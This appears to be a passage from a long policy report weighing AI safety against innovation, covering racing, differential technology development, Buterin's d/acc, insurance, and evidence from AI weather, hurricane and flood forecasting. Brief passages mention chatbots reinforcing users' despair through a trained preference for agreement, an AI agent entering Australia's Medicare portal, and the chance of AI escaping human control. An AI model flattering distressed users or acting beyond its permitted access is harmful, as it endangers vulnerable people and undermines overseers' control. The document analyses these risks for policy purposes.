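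The same authors address the claim that America must race because China will. They give two countries 3 points each if neither races. A country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, advocates of racing would give each 2 points, but the authors reduce this to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. With these numbers, a country still scores higher by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Their case therefore works only if a country can influence its rival, through agreements or deterrence, or if a race between both is worse than losing. The authors note that human extinction might well be worse.

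The argument about slow institutions seems right, and it is the best reason to begin work on safeguards before the danger is certain. But a delay improves safety only if governments use it well, and the argument doesn't show whether they would or how much time society needs.

### Reasons for doubt

Slow institutions can also delay the danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm, and they expect a faulty system to fail in small ways before anyone trusts it with something important. They don't dismiss the risks, and both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

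The OpenAI incidents partly fit their view, since these failures did limited damage and gave the company a chance to correct its methods. But slow adoption protects an organisation much less from agents run by others than from its own bad decisions about AI. Australia had not adopted the agent that entered its Medicare portal.

Others think Christiano's dates are too early. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which would leave time for several rounds of legislation. But he also saw about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Such a system would not necessarily seize power, but a one-in-five chance of its arriving that soon weakens the case for waiting.

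The best-supported objection is that people using AI have caused most of the harm so far. Scammers, blackmailers and makers of fake sexual images already have victims. The UN panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. Evidence for loss of control comes mainly from laboratory studies, theory and incidents with limited damage. On this record, a government with a small budget would probably help more people by pursuing those who misuse AI, but the record is less useful for predicting what much stronger systems will do.

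Misuse and malfunction are also hard to separate. Families have gone to court alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides, in some cases after reinforcing a user's despair. These users were not attacking anyone, and the companies did not intend the deaths. The UN panel traces chatbots' tendency to reinforce users' feelings to people's preference for answers that agree with them, the same weakness in training that worries Christiano and Hinton.

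## The case that safeguards and innovation support each other

People who want both strong safeguards and fast innovation often conflate two claims. The stronger claim is that a single rule can increase both safety and innovation. The weaker claim is that some mix of rules makes AI much safer with only a small loss of innovation.

Suppose 100 clinics are considering an AI tool that drafts patient notes, and 40 would buy it untested. A new law requires outside testing, which raises the price, and 5 of those 40 decide not to buy. If 20 of the other clinics buy the tool because of the test results, the total rises to 55, and the stronger claim is true of this law. If only 3 do, the total falls to 38, and the stronger claim is false. The weaker claim may still be true, because preventing serious medical errors matters more than losing two customers.

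A rule that passes the stronger test should have few opponents. One that passes only the weaker test leaves some people worse off, and its supporters should identify who they are. Supporters should also define innovation, because the testing law could lead more clinics to use existing tools while slowing the invention of new ones.

### Differential technology development

One way to improve safety without giving up much is to change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came up with the idea. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned it into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and prioritizing those that reduce it.

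Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which draws on the paper he co-wrote, describes three kinds of technology to speed up. Safety technologies change the risky technology itself, as carbon capture changes a coal-fired power station. Defensive technologies limit the harm without changing the risky technology, as seat belts do in a crash. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power does.

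Sandberg puts more weight on speeding up protective technologies than on banning dangerous ones, because bans have a mixed record. They tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single body makes and enforces the rules. Frontier models meet only the first condition, since training them takes huge data centres, and an open-weight model meets none of them once it has been downloaded.

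Solar power is his example of successful acceleration. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total shipped. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to 11 per cent of its original level, so early support for a protective technology can bring benefits long after the support ends.

Acceleration also needs less agreement than a ban, because a protective project needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each independently have a 20 per cent chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. Restraint is harder to maintain because one developer's mistake is enough to break it. With ten developers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases such a model is also 89 per cent.

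This kind of steering requires knowing which technologies are protective, and people have often guessed wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber.

Sandberg accepts that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. That is a serious concession for AI, because so many of its abilities are dual use, including some that come from safety research. In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that methods for overseeing very capable systems could also help developers build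 systems beyond what people can reliably monitor.

The approach looks much stronger for technologies with one direct effect. Software that screens orders for synthetic DNA makes pathogens harder to obtain and is of little use to anyone seeking them. Sandbrink and colleagues add that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. For example, a government can pay for DNA screening even if it can't recall an open-weight model.

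### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, also wants to favour defensive technologies, but he cares about who controls them too. He published the essay "My techno-optimism" in late 2023 in response to Andreessen's manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). He agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but he treated AI as a possible exception because it might replace humans instead of serving them. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 per cent.

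Buterin (2025) calls his position d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up defences against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. His examples include air filters, wastewater monitoring, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions.

Decentralisation matters to Buterin because whoever runs a central defence can become a danger. A state might prevent some terrorism by recording everyone's conversations and having AI search them. Buterin rules this out. Differential technology development doesn't by itself, although Sandbrink and colleagues want a broader review of each option. Buterin also points out that a central authority can be wrong, and cites the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid-19 is airborne. But he doesn't think spreading power is enough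 without defence. If attacking is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power.

In his 2023 essay, Buterin said little about what to hold back, beyond asking people not to build risky forms of superintelligence. Critics replied that human-level AI might be only three years away, too soon for better defences to spread, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work. He found this the most compelling objection. In 2025 he backed liability rules. If he became convinced these were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

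One version of this would put a control chip in industrial AI hardware, which would stop running unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so the bodies could not make an exception for a favoured company. But any one of them could halt large-scale AI everywhere by refusing to sign. That would give each body great power, even though the plan grew out of distrust of central control. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their armed forces from safety rules.

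### Societal resilience

Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of each. An organisation can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login. It can absorb the attack by isolating infected machines while backup systems keep essential services running, and recover by restoring data from offline copies without paying a ransom. Reporting the incident helps everyone adapt.

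This appeals to people who want both safety and innovation because it places few limits on AI developers. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance in a given year and would do $100 million of damage, the expected damage is $10 million. Halving either number reduces that to $5 million. A guardrail on a model lowers the chance of an attack, while offline copies lower the damage whether the attacker used a company's model, an open-weight one or no AI at all.

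The Singapore Consensus made resilience a fourth area of safety research in 2026, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control of systems in use. Its contributors had concluded from the growing number of incidents that prevention was not enough. Resilience measures include monitoring how AI spreads and giving AI agents identities so that people can trace what the agents do.

Current resilience efforts are "uneven and largely untested", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-made content are not. Research on disasters and public health suggests that resilience measures reduce harm, though neglecting one part of a system can undo much of the preparation elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because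 airline staff couldn't get to work.

Resilience is also underfunded, since a company that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience. If much of that money went to resilience, it would transform the field.

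Countries with weak institutions will probably get these defences last. A new model can reach users in most of the world within days, while training staff and building medical stockpiles take years. In 2022 a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies cost Costa Rica about 2.4 per cent of its annual GDP, as Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) note in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*.

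It is hard to tell which countries are ready. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose rating each country on its vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. When they tried this on Australia, they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail and had no baseline for judging whether it was resilient enough. Poorer governments usually have less data. A policy of light rules plus resilience may therefore suit rich countries but leave poor ones without the resilience.

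### Trust and adoption

The stronger claim rests mainly on the trust argument. A clinic can't inspect a model itself, and it has good reason to doubt the seller's assurances. If the law holds the seller responsible for failures, the clinic can buy with more confidence. Guterres applied this argument to whole industries at the Security Council on 24 November 2026. He said aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "earned that trust because we acted to hold their makers to account", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

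A rule may help even the companies that dislike it, because one company's accident can put customers off a whole industry. Each company benefits when the others are careful but is tempted to save money on its own precautions. The Singapore Consensus cites well-known accidents in nuclear energy and the space shuttle program that set back everyone in those fields. It also notes that Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for the same customers, and it describes worries about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to adopting AI agents.

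Wiaterek and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, extend the argument to poorer countries. They say lasting innovation depends on safety and security. They cite the success of M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile payment service whose security and institutional backing reassured users. They contrast it with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, and blame that failure on neglect of local risks such as limited engineering capacity.

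These examples are fairly weak evidence. Kenyans may have adopted M-PESA mainly because it was convenient, and Wiaterek and colleagues don't compare it with a less secure service. They also say that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, so safety rules have less room to increase it, though one bad failure could destroy that trust. Nuclear energy fits poorly on Guterres's list, because governments regulate it very strictly and many people still distrust it. Aviation and medicine may also have won trust through better engineering, and only a closer study of their history could show how much regulation contributed.

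Many customers don't wait for proof of safety. Revenues from frontier models grew by over 400 per cent in a year, according to the Singapore Consensus, while incidents were increasing. The trust argument is probably right about hospitals and banks deciding whether to let an agent act for them, since they would suffer the consequences of its mistakes, but it is less convincing for a student using a free chatbot.

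The contributors also noted that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives had not been enough to make companies act. If safety reliably paid for itself, those companies would already have taken the precautions. The stronger claim is therefore more plausible for rules that bind a whole industry than for voluntary measures by one company.

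### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a way to make safety pay. In Davos in January 2026 he suggested that governments could regulate AI indirectly through liability, for example by requiring insurance for developers and for deployers, the companies that offer AI systems to users, according to Digital Watch. An insurer would set the price roughly like this:

premium = *p* × *D* × (1 + *m*)

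Here *p* is the chance of a claim in a year, *D* is the damage the insurer would pay for, and *m* is its margin for costs and profit. Suppose an AI agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage and the margin is 30 per cent, so the premium is $1.3 million. If a better sandbox cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent, the premium falls to $325,000, so the company gains from any sandbox that costs less than $975,000 a year.

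Liability without insurance gives a small company much less reason to be careful. A company with only $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the same sandbox saves it an average of just $150,000 a year. Insurance premiums also vary with risk, unlike the fixed audit costs that David Sacks objects to, so a start-up with a fairly harmless product should pay little.

But insurers work from records of past claims, and AI models change within months. An insurer that can't estimate *p* may charge a start-up far too much or refuse to cover it, and if insurance is compulsory, a refusal amounts to a ban. Claims could also arrive together, because a single flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires are mostly independent. Insurers would therefore cap what they pay, and premiums would give companies no incentive to prevent damage above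 the cap, including the catastrophes that worry Bengio most.

Legislators would also have to decide who is liable. Buterin prefers to start with users, because they choose what to do with a model, and to add deployers and developers because many users could never pay for a disaster. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and does catastrophic harm with it, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers. That rule would be hard on a rural hospital with old machines and no security staff.

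### Costs that "both" can hide

Some choices remain difficult under any mix of rules, such as whether to release an open-weight model, since the developer permanently gives up control over its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from successive open-weight releases can add up, even if each looks acceptable. If ten releases each raised the total risk by 3 per cent, the risk would end up 34 per cent higher, but officials who judge one release at a time may never find one worth stopping.

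The weaker claim is most credible for safeguards that put developers at little competitive disadvantage. The Singapore Consensus holds that countries and companies can agree on research priorities and share much of what they learn "at little to no competitive cost". This is plausible for incident reports and testing methods, but much less so for a rule that makes a company wait months before releasing a model, because its rivals can use the time to catch up.

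How much innovation is worth giving up also depends on how likely a disaster is. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said that going ahead at full speed would make sense if the chance of AI escaping human control were one in 10,000, but would be "completely crazy" if it were one in two. He found it unclear whether the benefits justified the risk if the chance were between 1 and 10 per cent. A balanced mix of rules is most attractive to people whose estimates fall in that middle range. Paul Christiano, whose estimates are far above that range, has reason to accept a much larger loss of innovation than Yann LeCun does.

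## Weather and floods: whether better AI forecasts protect people

Weather is the easiest place to test the claim that AI saves lives, because every forecast can be checked within days and forecasters keep records of their errors. In the earlier calculation of the harm from delay, *s* was the share of lives whose saving depends on AI. For weather hazards, *s* depends on whether AI forecasts are more accurate than the ones they replace, and whether the extra accuracy changes what people do before a storm or flood. There is plenty of evidence on accuracy, but the evidence on what people do comes from a handful of field trials.

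### How a learned weather model works

A traditional weather model requires a supercomputer. It divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from an estimate of the current pressure, wind, temperature and humidity in each cell, and solves the equations of physics to calculate how they will change.

A learned model starts from the same kind of estimate but doesn't solve the equations. Its developers train it on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of several decades of the world's weather that combines observations with a physics model. They give the learned model the state of the atmosphere at one moment, have it predict the state a few hours later, and adjust its parameters to shrink the error. After many repetitions, its parameters capture how one state tends to lead to the next. To make a forecast, the model predicts the next state from today's conditions, then uses that prediction to predict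 the following state, and so on. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 predictions.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, began running a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based model in 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If 17 of the 51 show extreme rain over a river basin, forecasters can estimate the chance at about a third. ECMWF (2025) reported that the new system makes forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based model and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

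The learned model is also more accurate than the physics model on most measures. Its errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower for most variables, up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rain, it adds up to a day of lead time, so at best its five-day forecast is as good as the physics model's four-day forecast. It is also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, though it tends to underestimate their strength.

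ECMWF has kept its physics model for good reasons. The physics model uses a 9 km grid, while the learned model's 31 km grid is too coarse to represent a narrow valley. The learned model also gets its starting conditions from a physics-based process that merges observations from around the world. If a government closed its weather stations because AI had made forecasting cheap, the AI forecasts would probably get worse.

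### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours. After the season, it measures how far each predicted position was from the storm's actual position (the track error). In 2025 it used AI models in live forecasting for the first time, including one it had developed with Google DeepMind. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, compared the official forecasts with the models on the same cases. The table gives average track errors in kilometres, converted from nautical miles.

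| Forecast | Atlantic, 36 hours | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 36 hours | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 78 | 151 | 312 | 65 | 97 | 207 |
| Google DeepMind | 64 | 123 | 321 | 64 | 84 | 162 |
| ECMWF physics model | 98 | 190 | 323 | 88 | 131 | 252 |
| US physics model (GFS) | 119 | 238 | 671 | 77 | 145 | 295 |

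In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day forecasts had an error 18 per cent smaller than the official forecasts, but the official forecasts were slightly better at five days. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's advantage was largest at four and five days. The five-day figures are based on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms, so luck may explain some of the difference.

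The National Hurricane Center issues hurricane warnings about 36 hours before dangerous winds arrive. At that range, DeepMind's error in forecasting the position of Atlantic storms was about 13 km smaller than the official forecast's. This helps people near the edges of a warning area, but strong winds often reach more than 100 km from a storm's centre, so most people in the area would have received the same warning with either forecast.

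Forecasters had DeepMind's output for most of the season, so the accuracy of the official forecast partly reflects the model's skill.

AI has made less difference to forecasts of a storm's strength. DeepMind's model and the official forecasters were about equally accurate in the Atlantic, and the forecasters were more accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. Atlantic storms often strengthened very quickly in 2025, and official intensity errors for forecasts made 60 hours or more ahead were 40 to 50 per cent above their five-year average. A storm that strengthens by two categories overnight is especially dangerous because people have prepared for a weaker one.

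AI forecasting's best-known success was with Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said the AI models identified its likely track and strength very early, though the storm was hard to forecast. He warned against judging a model by one storm and said traditional models had done better on others. He also said the official forecast is better than any individual model. That may be true over several seasons, but according to his colleagues' figures, it was not true for Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead in 2025.

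DeepMind's lead grew in 2026. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, compared forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track forecasts beat every other publicly available model, and at five days they beat the official forecast by as much as 30 per cent, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its intensity forecasts only matched the official ones, and a weighted blend of several models did best.

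Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had one hurricane all year, Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry called DeepMind's forecast of Isaias "another huge win" but stressed that AI models differ a great deal. In 2025, ECMWF's learned model predicted storm intensity less accurately than a simple estimate from past storms. Its developers have since written a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on that season's storms, though so far only for the version that makes a single forecast.

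AI forecasts can also be unsteady. When Hurricane Lowell sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its successive forecasts swung back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Forecasters deliberately give up a little accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. If a county orders an evacuation, cancels it and orders it again, it pays twice, and some residents will ignore the second order.

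### Whether AI can forecast record-breaking weather

A forecasting model can be excellent on average and still fail on the days when weather kills people. Learned models seem especially likely to fail this way because they learn from past weather, and a record-breaking event exceeds anything in that location's past. In a global study, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, particularly for heat, and that physics models did better.

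Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that much of this result comes from how the earlier studies scored forecasts. Those studies mostly tested AI models that give a single number. Developers usually train such models to minimise the squared error, which a model does by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes.

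Suppose a town's record is 38°C, and a given day has a 30 per cent chance of reaching 40°C and a 70 per cent chance of reaching 34°C. A model trained to minimise mean squared error forecasts the average, 35.8°C, and so never predicts a record. A single run of a physics model predicts one of the two outcomes. If it predicts each as often as it occurs, it correctly predicts three in ten of the records, so it scores better in a study limited to record-breaking days. But it also predicts a record on three in ten of the other days, and such a study excludes those false alarms. Over all days, the physics run has a mean squared error of 15.1, compared with 7.6 for the model that forecasts the average.

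A hospital preparing for a heatwave needs the 30 per cent, which neither number provides. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which do give probabilities, and scored them partly with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability of a record, and *o* is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. In the example, a forecaster who always states 30 per cent scores 0.21 on average. One who never predicts a record scores 0.30, and the single physics run, which in effect always gives a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, scores 0.42. Missed records and false alarms both raise the score, and a forecaster does best by stating the true probability.

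A study compared two of Google's AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 21 and 24 per cent better. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the better AI ensemble. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physics forecast made 12 hours earlier.

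Weather offices, however, normally correct raw output like this for known errors before publishing it. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction to the physics ensemble, it missed as few records as the AI ensembles did, though its Brier score was still worse. Forecasters therefore already knew how to obtain part of AI's advantage over the raw physics forecasts.

The results also depend on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 local heat records, and only 317,000 appear in both. The AI ensembles did clearly better than the physics ensemble when checked against one reconstruction, but the physics ensemble sometimes did better when checked against the other. The AI ensembles also did better, by 7 to 19 per cent, when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations.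 That is fairly good evidence, though it covers one year and one kind of weather.

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared wind forecasts from ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles at 9,246 stations in the autumn of 2025. Before statistical correction, the physics forecasts were about 4 per cent better at every range up to 15 days, possibly because of their finer grid. After it, they kept a clear lead only for roughly the first four days. This result differs from the heat study's but doesn't contradict it, because the wind study tested a different AI model and looked at all wind speeds rather than records.

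The best evidence on heat favours AI, so it no longer seems right to say that physics models are better at extremes in general. It is still unclear which is better at predicting the torrential rain behind many floods. Wessel and colleagues leave that question open because such events are so rare that they are hard to analyse statistically. *Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, ECMWF, 2026) likewise describes AI's ability to predict extreme events as "an open question".

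### When a warning is worth acting on

Even a perfect probability does nothing until somebody decides how high it has to be before they act. The standard answer is the cost-loss rule. If protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* when the flood comes, a person who acts pays *C* every time, while a person who never acts loses *p* × *L* on average. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C* / *L*

If moving a shop's stock upstairs costs $10 and saves $100 of goods in a flood, the shopkeeper should move it whenever the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. Over 100 warnings that each carry a 15 per cent chance of a flood, moving the stock every time costs $1,000, while leaving it loses $1,500 of goods on average. The shopkeeper saves $500 even though about 85 of the warnings are false alarms. A warning system can therefore be good despite many false alarms, particularly for rare events, where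 false alarms are hard to avoid.

The threshold varies between users. A hospital that would spend $60 on evacuation for every $100 of harm it prevents should evacuate only when the chance is above 60 per cent. A single yes-or-no alert can't suit both the hospital and the shopkeeper, so publishing the probability helps.

The rule also works only if the stated probabilities are right. In Wessel and colleagues' data, record heat occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics ensemble had forecast. If the same ratio held for every forecast, a stated 8 per cent would mean about 12 per cent, and somebody with a 10 per cent threshold would wrongly do nothing. The ratio for Google's newer ensemble was about 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. For decisions like these, reliable probabilities may be more useful than reducing the error in a hurricane's forecast track by a few kilometres.

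The rule understates the harm of false alarms, because people who have moved their stock nine times for nothing may not move it a tenth time. It also doesn't account for people who can't afford the $10, however good the odds are.

People who receive a disaster warning often cannot act on it. The share who could do so was three-quarters in upper-middle-income countries but less than half in poorer ones. Reuters' *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (2026) attributes these figures to a survey cited in a draft UN report. According to the draft, 136 countries have some early warning capacity, but only 64 of them have all four parts of an early warning system: knowledge of the risk, forecasting, getting the warning out, and preparing to respond.

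Because each part depends on the one before, their success rates multiply. If forecasters in a district predict 80 per cent of floods, alerts reach 60 per cent of households, and 45 per cent of those households can act, only about 22 per cent of households are protected in a typical flood. Raising the forecasters' success rate to 90 per cent would bring that to 24 per cent, while raising the share who can act to 75 per cent would bring it to 36 per cent. A large gain in forecasting can therefore produce a small gain in safety. These numbers are invented, apart from the last two, which roughly follow the survey.

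Some gaps in flood warning systems can be filled cheaply. In an eastern suburb of Lima where floods and mudslides struck in 2017, Raquel Izarra measures the rain on her roof twice a day with a homemade gauge and sends the readings to the authorities on WhatsApp. More than 60 of her neighbours also volunteer.

### Volunteers and flood alerts in Bihar

Google's flood forecasts reach people mainly through alerts on Android phones, which few people own in the Indian state of Bihar. Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, designed a trial to test whether local volunteers could reach people without these phones. They randomly assigned 160 panchayats, local councils that each cover a few villages, to have volunteers who passed on Google's alerts by loudspeaker, by phone and from door to door. The other 159 had no volunteers, but people there with suitable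 phones still got the alerts.

Early results are encouraging. IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes* (2025) reports that in 2023, households in areas with volunteers received 3.5 more alerts on average than other households, an increase of 503 per cent from an implied base of about 0.7. They were also 83 per cent more likely to get an alert before the water arrived, and 91 per cent more likely to say they trusted the alerts completely. They spent roughly 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 less on treating injuries. Among the households with the worst flooding, those in areas with volunteers were less likely to mortgage assets or take out new loans.

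The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme saves households $12 to $36 in medical costs in a season of severe flooding. If only one season in five is severe and the programme saves nothing in the others, the average saving is still $2.40 to $7.30 per dollar. The estimate may change, because the results are preliminary and the surveyors reached about 79 per cent of the sample.

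An AI forecast triggered the alerts in both groups, so the trial measured what the volunteers added and can't show what the AI contributed. The volunteers might have done nearly as well with a loudspeaker and a decent conventional forecast, or the AI forecast might have been essential because no other forecast covered those rivers. The trial does show that a good forecast sent only to smartphones misses most of the people it could help.

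### Cash before or after the flood

Aid agencies can also use forecasts to decide when to send money. The World Food Programme usually gets cash to people two or three months after a flood. Under its newer approach, it sends the money as soon as the forecast probability of a flood passes a set level.

Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested the timing of cash aid in *Fast Action for Floods*, a study run in Nepal in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024. They randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the cash earlier or later. Households in Nepal got about $115, either within days of the flood's peak or about six weeks after it. Households in Bangladesh got about $41, either two days before the peak or a month after it. Everyone received the same flood warning.

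A few weeks after the flood, the households that received early cash were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet, mostly because more of them ate meat. They were also less depressed (by 0.10 standard deviations) and more satisfied with their lives (by 0.18).

At that point the other households were still waiting for their cash, so some gap was almost inevitable. A later comparison, made after both groups had been paid, was more informative and found them doing equally well. Early cash had spared people some hardship during the flood without leaving them worse off afterwards. Researchers used a third group in Bangladesh, which was paid last, to check that the benefits of early cash lasted at least two months.

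The gains are modest, as one might expect from a payment of $41. *The importance of being early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-lasting effect from cash sent in Bangladesh five days before the forecast flood peak. Recipients were better off during the flood and three months later, and they lost fewer assets.

Neither study tested AI. The payments in Nepal depended on the Global Flood Awareness System, a European Union forecasting service. The payments in Bangladesh depended on the same service combined with national forecasts. Pople and colleagues describe their forecasts as hydrological modelling. This evidence supports acting early on any good forecast available.

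Christian and colleagues also point out that their trial doesn't measure the cost of sending money to the wrong place, since the flood came after they had chosen the recipients. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, has experienced a case in which the expected flood didn't come.

### GiveDirectly's payments on AI forecasts

In March 2023, as Cyclone Freddy approached Mozambique for the second time, Google's model predicted that rivers would rise to dangerous levels. Three days before the expected rise, GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages, about $940,000 in all. Severe floods hit other villages nearby but did not reach those 11.

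The forecast was only part of the problem. The charity could see that Freddy would probably do most damage much farther north, but it couldn't pay people there because it had registered nobody. The money it did pay wasn't wasted, since 90 per cent of the recipients had lived through a significant flood in the previous year. Cash is therefore unusual in helping people even when the alarm is false, whereas an unnecessary evacuation doesn't benefit them. Flooded villages that got no early payment were the ones that lost out. Recipients also said they would have needed the money sooner to prepare properly.

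A second attempt, in the Nigerian state of Kogi in 2024, went better. GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to estimate how much of each community would flood, and paid when the estimate reached 20 per cent. It also asked residents to watch the river, and says they caught some early floods that the AI alone might have missed. It paid 3,250 people between two and eight weeks before the flood peak, according to GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025). The charity's summary says over 4,600 were paid before the peak, but the charity also reports that about 1,400 of them received their money three days after it.

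All 53 communities flooded, which suggests the locations were well chosen. But this is a weak test of the forecasts, because a trigger can't produce a false alarm in a place that floods anyway. GiveDirectly also reports that recipients' weekly incomes more than doubled and that the share facing food shortages fell from 97 to 7 per cent, but it gives no comparison group. Incomes may have risen partly because the flood was over, and recipients had also received a second payment of $210.

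These pilots used AI but had no randomised comparison, so they can't show whether AI made people safer. GiveDirectly planned a much larger randomised trial for 2026 in northern Bangladesh, covering more than 100,000 families, according to Rest of World. It had published no results by early December. The charity's humanitarian manager, Federico Barreras, described the aim as gathering evidence on early cash, so even this trial may not isolate the effect of AI. To do that, researchers would have to use AI forecasts to trigger payments in some districts and conventional forecasts in others, then compare how many floods each method missed and how much money went to villages that stayed dry.

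Until someone runs such a trial, the best guess is that *s* is well above zero but smaller than the forecast records suggest. A government in Bihar with a fixed budget would probably protect more people by paying for volunteers than by buying a better forecast. In places with no usable flood forecast, AI may make the larger difference, because volunteers need a forecast to pass on.

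## Disease: earlier warning of outbreaks and the risk of biological misuse

Outbreak warnings are harder to check than weather forecasts, because usually nobody knows exactly when an outbreak began and officials may take weeks to confirm it. Some of the knowledge needed to fight a pathogen could also help someone make one, a worry that flood forecasting doesn't raise.

### From a news story to an alert

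The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system that searches public information for signs of outbreaks. More than 125 countries use it, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026). Version 2.0 reached users in September 2025 with AI tools, new sources and a better multilingual interface, according to the EIOS newsletter.

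The software first collects hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of public sources. It doesn't use patient records. Clinics and laboratories report cases through separate national systems, which are more reliable but slower and mostly count diseases that doctors already recognise. A local newspaper may report an unexplained fever at a school before the illness has a name in any of those systems.

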